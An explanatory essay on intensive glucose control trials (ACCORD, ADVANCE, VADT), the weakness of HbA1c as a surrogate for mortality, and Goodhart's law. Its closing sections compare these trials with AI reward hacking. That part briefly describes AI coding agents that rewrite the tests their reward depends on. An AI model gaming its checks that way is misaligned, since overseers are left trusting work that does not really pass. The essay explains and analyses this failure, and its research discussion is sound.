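Two other large trials compared intensive with standard glucose control in people with long-standing type 2 diabetes. ADVANCE based its intensive treatment on the sulfonylurea gliclazide, and the Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT) enrolled US military veterans whose blood sugar was poorly controlled. The results in the table come from Giorgino and colleagues, and the HbA1c levels at entry and hypoglycaemia rates come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*.

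| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| Median HbA1c at entry | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| HbA1c reached, intensive and standard | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.5% and 7.3% | 6.9% and 8.4% |
| Intensive-arm patients with severe hypoglycaemia | 16.2% | 2.7% | 21.1% |
| Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.06) | 1.07 (0.81 to 1.42) |

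ADVANCE is the best evidence that an HbA1c of about 6.5% is not lethal in itself. Its patients were slightly older than ACCORD's and about as likely to have cardiovascular disease, and they reached almost the same HbA1c without an increase in deaths. However, they started much closer to that level and had far fewer episodes of severe hypoglycaemia. ADVANCE therefore does not rule out harm from the intensive treatment that ACCORD's doctors used to reach it.

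Severe hypoglycaemia was even more common in VADT than in ACCORD, but VADT found no clear excess of deaths. In a larger trial, this would be evidence against hypoglycaemia as the cause of the excess deaths in ACCORD. But VADT had only 1,791 patients, and ACCORD's hazard ratio for death, 1.22, is well within VADT's confidence interval.

If the treatments were equally safe, chance would produce a gap as wide as the one between ACCORD and ADVANCE in about 2 comparisons out of 100. This suggests a real difference between the strategies or the patients, though people make the comparison because ACCORD's result was striking. Combining the three hazard ratios, weighted by precision, gives about 1.02 (0.92 to 1.12). Giorgino and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 13 trials with 34,533 patients, which found no significant effect of intensive treatment on total or cardiovascular deaths. Other meta-analyses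 found 15 to 17% fewer nonfatal heart attacks with intensive treatment.

In observational studies, mortality rises by about 13% for each percentage-point increase in HbA1c. For the 0.8-point gap between the groups in ADVANCE, this predicts a hazard ratio of about 0.91, which is well inside the trial's confidence interval. The ADVANCE result is therefore compatible with the benefit that doctors had hoped for, and also with no benefit.

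A benefit might have needed longer to appear, so Reaven, Emanuele and colleagues (2019), in *Intensive Glucose Control in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, followed the VADT patients for about 15 years. The hazard ratio for death was 1.02 (0.88 to 1.18), which gives no evidence that intensive treatment prolonged life. Major cardiovascular events were 17% less common in the intensive arm while its HbA1c was lower, but this advantage ended once HbA1c in the two arms converged. This is some evidence that lower blood sugar modestly protects the heart for as long as it is maintained.

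### HbA1c as a surrogate for death

ACCORD was a single trial of one strategy, so researchers have to compare many trials to find out whether HbA1c generally predicts how diabetes treatments affect mortality. They need to check whether the treatments that lower HbA1c more also prevent more deaths.

Baechle, Scherler and colleagues (2022), in *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?*, did this for 205 randomised trials of glucose-lowering drugs. From each trial they took the difference in HbA1c between two treatment groups and the difference in deaths between the same groups. Some trials had more than two groups, so there were 346 such pairs. They then fitted a line through the pairs and applied three tests for a valid surrogate:

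- The line should have a slope, meaning that a larger effect on HbA1c goes with a larger effect on mortality.
- It should pass through zero, so that a treatment with no effect on HbA1c has no effect on mortality.
- The correlation between the two effects should be 1.

Baechle and colleagues concluded that HbA1c is not a valid surrogate for mortality. The correlation between HbA1c and the logarithm of the relative risk of death was −0.010, with a confidence interval from −0.145 to 0.134.

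The data are too sparse to support such a firm conclusion. The typical trial lasted 26 weeks, and there were only 361 deaths, about one for each pair, whereas ACCORD alone had 460 by the time the intensive treatment ended. With so few deaths, the mortality difference in most trials is nearly all chance, so even a perfect surrogate could have shown a correlation close to zero. The estimated slope was 0.129, which means about 12% fewer deaths for each point of HbA1c lowered, almost exactly what the observational studies predict. But its confidence interval ran from −0.043 to 0.302, so the data are also consistent with no relationship. The fair reading is that nobody has validated HbA1c as a surrogate for death. That is a good reason not to rely on it, but it does not show that HbA1c fails as a surrogate.

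Larger trials with more deaths would be more informative, and regulators have since required drug companies to run them. These cardiovascular outcome trials enrol people at high risk and count heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Baechle and colleagues excluded these trials but cite an earlier meta-analysis of 19 of them, in which the correlation between effects on HbA1c and on mortality was also inconclusive, at 0.33 (−0.15 to 0.68). Another review of outcome trials found that various diabetes drugs reduced major cardiac events, and that the reduction correlated strongly with the fall in HbA1c (0.88).

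Baechle and colleagues don't think this vindicates HbA1c. Doctors in these trials could adjust patients' other glucose-lowering drugs in both groups, so the remaining difference in HbA1c is a poor measure of what the tested drug did to blood sugar. They think any convincing effect on mortality most likely came from something other than glucose lowering. This matters for two newer classes of drug that act on more than blood sugar: SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, and GLP-1 receptor agonists, which imitate a gut hormone. HbA1c will understate the value of a drug that protects the heart by another route, and overstate the value of one that harms it. Metformin may be an older example, since it lowers HbA1c only modestly but had an unexpectedly large cardiovascular benefit.

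### The dispute over surrogates in diabetes care

In *The idolatry of the surrogate*, the diabetes specialists Yudkin, Lipska and Montori (2011) argued that their field's obsession with surrogates was damaging care. They cited drugs that lower HbA1c but increase cardiovascular risk. They also argued that treatments usually change surrogates much more than outcomes such as blindness or death, so doctors and patients who watch the surrogate come to expect too much from treatment. Yudkin (2012), in *This House Believes That Surrogate Markers Are Of No Use*, a debate at the Royal College of Physicians in London, added that patients rarely get enough information to decide for themselves whether a target is worth pursuing.

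Baechle and colleagues note that only seven of the 26 trials behind the US approvals of diabetes drugs from 2003 to 2012 came with any discussion of why HbA1c was a suitable surrogate.

Defenders of glucose control reply that critics have generalised from heart disease to every outcome. *Value of glycaemic control in diabetes*, a letter to the *Lancet*, argued that the reaction against "glucocentricity" had gone too far. In the London debate, Bethel asked what HbA1c was supposed to be a surrogate for, and put eye, foot and kidney complications ahead of heart attacks and death. On those complications the defence is fairly strong. Intensive treatment slowed retinopathy in ACCORD and reduced kidney disease in ADVANCE. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a large trial in type 1 diabetes, it cut small-vessel complications by 40 to 70%, but severe hypoglycaemia became two to three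 times as common.

Much of the evidence on eyes and kidneys also rests on surrogates, which weakens the defence of HbA1c. Doctors often detect early kidney disease from small amounts of protein in the urine, and most of ACCORD's retinopathy progression was visible only in photographs. Patients could also reasonably ask whether the benefit to their eyes justifies the added risk of death. In ACCORD, roughly three patients avoided a worsening of retinopathy for each extra death.

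## How far ACCORD illustrates Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Well before ACCORD, statisticians were asking when doctors can trust a surrogate. The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), which appeared in the same month that CAST's investigators stopped encainide and flecainide. Under his standard, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. In practice, this means treatment and outcome must be independent given the surrogate. If HbA1c met this standard as a surrogate for death, then once you knew a patient's HbA1c, you could not predict their risk of dying any better by learning which treatment they received.

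Prentice's criterion requires a surrogate to account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Researchers can test this by fitting a model that predicts the outcome from the treatment, then adding the surrogate and checking whether the treatment's effect disappears, leaving a hazard ratio of 1. In ACCORD, the effect grew when Riddle and colleagues compared patients with the same average HbA1c, giving a hazard ratio of 1.82 for intensive treatment.

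However, the check can mislead even in a randomised trial. In *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers measure the surrogate after treatment has begun, so other factors can affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Part of the 1.82 probably reflects this, because intensive-arm patients whose HbA1c stayed high may have been sicker to begin with.

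A treatment can harm people even when its surrogate satisfies Prentice's criterion. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) constructed an imaginary population in which the criterion holds exactly, the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, and a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome. The treatment still harms 23.5% of people, but it helps slightly more people than it harms, so the average outcome improves by 3 percentage points and the harm is hidden.

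### How a better surrogate can go with more deaths

A surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet worsens the outcome itself. In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao and Parast (2026) call the antiarrhythmic drugs the most famous case. ACCORD also fits the definition, provided the increase in deaths was real.

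A treatment can improve a surrogate and still do harm by a path that bypasses it. Baechle and colleagues note that the drug troglitazone clearly lowered glucose but left the market because of severe side effects. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials*, a paper on measuring ageing, likewise attributes the harm in ACCORD to effects of intensive treatment other than the change in HbA1c. It wrongly describes that harm as an increase in cardiovascular events, when the increase was in deaths.

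A surrogate can also mislead when a common cause affects both it and the outcome. Treating the surrogate is then usually just useless, as scrubbing a smoker's yellow fingers does not prevent lung cancer. It would do harm only if the common cause hid an effect in the opposite direction. For example, long-standing diabetes might raise both HbA1c and the death rate, while lowering HbA1c was itself dangerous. ADVANCE makes this explanation unlikely for ACCORD, because patients in ADVANCE reached almost the same HbA1c without extra deaths.

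The paradox can also arise because patients differ. Suppose a drug lowers HbA1c by two points in half of patients and raises it by half a point in the other half, and the risk of death rises with HbA1c only in the second half. Average HbA1c falls by 0.75 points, but more patients die. ACCORD looks a little like this, since the extra deaths were among intensive-arm patients whose HbA1c stayed high. But high HbA1c alone would not explain why they died more often than standard-arm patients with the same HbA1c.

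*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele turned these three possibilities into questions for anyone considering a surrogate. The surrogate is more trustworthy if the answer to each is "probably not". When ACCORD began enrolling in 2001, a careful doctor could not have answered "probably not" to the question about harm by another path, because the trial's planners considered drug combinations a possible safety concern.

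### A rough calculation for ACCORD

ACCORD's figures allow a rough estimate of how large the harm by other paths would have to be. Hazard ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

log(total effect) = log(effect through HbA1c) + log(effect by other paths)

Observational studies had predicted a hazard ratio for death of 0.87 from the difference in HbA1c, but the observed ratio was 1.22. If lower HbA1c did reduce the death rate by 13%, as predicted, then everything else about intensive treatment raised it by about 40% (1.22 / 0.87 ≈ 1.40).

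This calculation is only illustrative because it assumes that the observational gradient is entirely causal and takes full effect within 3.5 years. If lowering HbA1c did nothing for survival, the hazard ratio for the other paths would be only 1.22. Even if 0.87 is right, the trial's confidence interval allows a hazard ratio for those paths anywhere from 1.16 to 1.68. Berzuini and Bernardinelli point out, in discussing CAST, that splitting an effect between paths requires assumptions that randomisation doesn't guarantee. Even a correct split would apply only to the treatment in the trial, so doctors could not use it to predict what happens if they lower HbA1c in some other way.

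The calculation still shows how little harm can reverse a modest benefit. A 13% reduction in deaths disappears once other paths raise the death rate by 15% (1 divided by 0.87 is about 1.15). Shafie Khorassani and colleagues make the general point that a treatment with a small expected effect carries some risk of a surrogate paradox, even if effects on the surrogate and on the outcome were strongly correlated across past trials.

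A drug can also do good through paths that bypass the surrogate. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives the example of Jardiance, an SGLT2 inhibitor that US regulators approved in 2014 for its effect on blood glucose. Two years later, results showed that it reduced cardiovascular deaths. Approving it based on the surrogate was the right decision, but if Baechle and colleagues are correct about such drugs, most of the benefit came from something other than lower glucose.

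### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The familiar version of Goodhart's law, about measures and targets, came later.

The original wording of Goodhart's law fits ACCORD only in part. Doctors tried hard to lower HbA1c, yet patients with a higher HbA1c continued to die at higher rates, especially in the intensive arm, so HbA1c was still a good way to identify patients at risk. But the arm with the lower HbA1c did not have fewer deaths, contrary to the prediction.

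*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expands on an earlier essay by Garrabrant and distinguishes four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If half the variation in a proxy is noise, an option that scores two points above average on the proxy will typically be only one point above average on the real goal. This happens with every imperfect proxy. It probably happened in CAST, since extra beats vary from day to day and some patients must have passed the run-in partly by luck. But this noise only shrinks a benefit, so it could explain a hazard ratio in ACCORD of 0.95 instead of 0.87, but not one of 1.22.

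In extremal failure, someone pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. People may have fitted too simple a formula to limited data, or the relationship itself may change past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it can measure.

The evidence is weak for the popular reading of ACCORD, that doctors pushed HbA1c too low. *Haemoglobin glycation index and risk for diabetes-related complications*, a study of ADVANCE patients, cites ACCORD as a reason to doubt that "the lower the better" always holds. But although the target was below 6.0%, the median patient reached 6.4%, a level that many people in the earlier observational studies already had. *The glucose triad and its role in comprehensive glycaemic control* reports that in the UKPDS data, patients below 6% had the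 lowest risk of complications. In ACCORD, the extra deaths were not concentrated among patients with low average HbA1c.

It is reasonable to call the treatment extreme, even though the HbA1c was not, since few patients outside a trial would have had so many drug changes in pursuit of such a low target. This could support the extremal reading, but the problem would then be how doctors lowered HbA1c, which is what Manheim and Garrabrant mean by a causal failure.

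ACCORD and CAST best fit the causal kind of failure, in which a proxy tracks the goal until somebody intervenes to change the proxy. The observational studies had compared people who happened to have low or high HbA1c. When ACCORD's doctors lowered HbA1c, the expected reduction in deaths did not follow. In CAST, patients with few extra heartbeats were at lower risk, but suppressing patients' extra beats with a drug did not lower their risk.

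CAST and ACCORD differ in how far the treatment missed the underlying problem. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case is a teacher who changes the grades, which improves the measure without improving what students learn. The CAST drugs did something similar if damaged heart muscle was causing both the extra beats and the deaths, because they suppressed the beats without repairing the muscle. In diabetes, the equivalent would be a blood transfusion, which can lower a patient's HbA1c reading by diluting the sugar-coated haemoglobin. ACCORD's doctors instead lowered patients' actual blood sugar, and high blood sugar probably does damage blood vessels.

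Even the causal form of Goodhart's law doesn't fully explain the results of ACCORD and CAST. Changing pupils' grades wastes effort but doesn't reduce what they know, whereas patients on the treatment in both trials died at a higher rate. To explain that, the treatment must have affected mortality through some path other than the surrogate. The theory of surrogates includes such paths, but the simplest causal models of Goodhart's law don't. The surrogate paradox therefore describes the two trials more exactly than Goodhart's law does.

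Adversarial failure requires someone else with different goals. In the standard example, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Nobody in ACCORD had a reason to manipulate the measure in this way. Doctors and patients wanted the patients to live, and the laboratory that measured HbA1c did not know the treatment groups. Drug companies gain from moving a surrogate when regulators or doctors accept it as proof, so adversarial failure may help explain how encainide and flecainide became so popular, but it does not explain why patients died in either trial.

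### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system satisfies the literal objective its designers gave it without doing what they intended. Reward hacking is a closely related term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as behaviour that maximises the reward while degrading or bypassing the real objective. In one pattern the survey covers, programmers want AI agents to write working code, but the reward depends on whether the code passes a set of tests, and some agents rewrite the tests.

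In ACCORD, as in reward hacking, the proxy improved while the goal got worse. Wang and colleagues cite a formal definition under which this is nearly enough to count as reward hacking. The definition covers any case in which optimising an imperfect proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. ACCORD would arguably qualify, with HbA1c as the proxy and survival as the objective.

ACCORD is a poor example of gaming in the narrower sense that most people use, where an agent scores well in a way its designers did not want, such as by rewriting its tests. ACCORD's doctors lowered blood sugar with approved drugs, as the protocol's designers intended. They did not even meet the literal objective for most patients, whose HbA1c never got below 6.0%. The designers were wrong about whether this treatment would prevent deaths, and a more precisely worded target would not have fixed that mistake.

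In defence of the comparison, a proxy can fail without anyone gaming it, and such failures matter just as much. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) distinguishes AI systems that exploit weaknesses in how people evaluate them from systems that fail to generalise beyond the tests. ACCORD belongs with the failures to generalise, because the link between HbA1c and survival held across people whose HbA1c differed naturally but did not carry over to differences that doctors produced with drugs.

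In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth analyses a model of proxy failure that contains no adversary. Several features of the world matter, the proxy covers only some of them, and resources are limited. Suppose that happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter equally, that the limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and that someone maximises happiness alone. Starting from 3 of each, they end up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The total falls from 6 to about 4.25 because producing more happiness used up the resources for beauty.

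Intensive treatment involved a trade of this sort, since patients had lower HbA1c but took more drugs, had more hypoglycaemia and gained more weight. The match is loose, though, because ACCORD's doctors aimed for a threshold rather than the lowest possible HbA1c, and they also monitored patients' weight and hypoglycaemia. Neth also shows that maximising a proxy is not always harmful, since the same process raises the total from 4 to 4.25 when it starts from 2 of each.

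### Optimisation pressure and the count of deaths

AI training also involves far more optimisation than ACCORD did. Doctors changed an intensive-arm patient's drugs or doses roughly 15 times over the trial, and nobody used the results to develop better and better strategies for lowering HbA1c. Training a large AI model takes a huge number of small adjustments, each favouring whatever scored well, so it has many more chances to find behaviour that scores well for the wrong reasons.

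In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that under strong optimisation, what developers want can become negatively correlated with the proxy and get worse without limit. They also argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. ACCORD offers little support for the first claim, because its optimisation pressure and the resulting harm were both moderate. With only two arms, the trial also can't show that there was a turning point. Showing one would take at least one more arm, to test whether a target of, say, 7% lowers mortality and a stricter one raises it.

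HbA1c was the target of treatment in ACCORD, but the investigators judged the strategy by the outcomes that mattered, which were heart attacks, strokes and deaths. If they had judged it by HbA1c, they would have reported a success.

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk about AI, compares optimising a surrogate to James Watt's governor, which adjusts a steam engine's steam supply to match demand. Optimisation is useful only while improvements in the surrogate match improvements in the goal, and a correlation between the two does not guarantee this. ACCORD's doctors ran a similar feedback loop when they measured HbA1c, compared it with the target and changed the drugs. Deaths were not part of that loop, but the independent committee monitored them separately and recommended ending the treatment. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to test a system on the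 real goal, using a measure not used in its training, and to give the testers the power to stop it.

AI safety researchers don't seem to use ACCORD much as an example. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate their categories with wind speeds, school tests and cobras, and the abstract of the talk on surrogate metrics mentions neither ACCORD nor CAST. Those who cite the antiarrhythmic drugs are mostly statisticians working on surrogates.

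*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes an example closer to ACCORD in subject, a simulation of diabetes treatment. A standard learning algorithm used limited data to propose changes to simulated patients' treatment. Its objective penalised low blood sugar, but across 200 trials it often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common. An alternative algorithm accepted a change only if the data gave enough confidence that it was safe. It never proposed such treatments, and could still improve treatment with three to six months of data.

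This looks like ACCORD, but in ACCORD the proxy improved. Here, when the standard algorithm made low blood sugar more common, its true score on its own objective also got worse. The objective penalised the right thing, but the algorithm had too little data to estimate correctly which treatments would score well. That is closer to the regressional kind of Goodhart failure.
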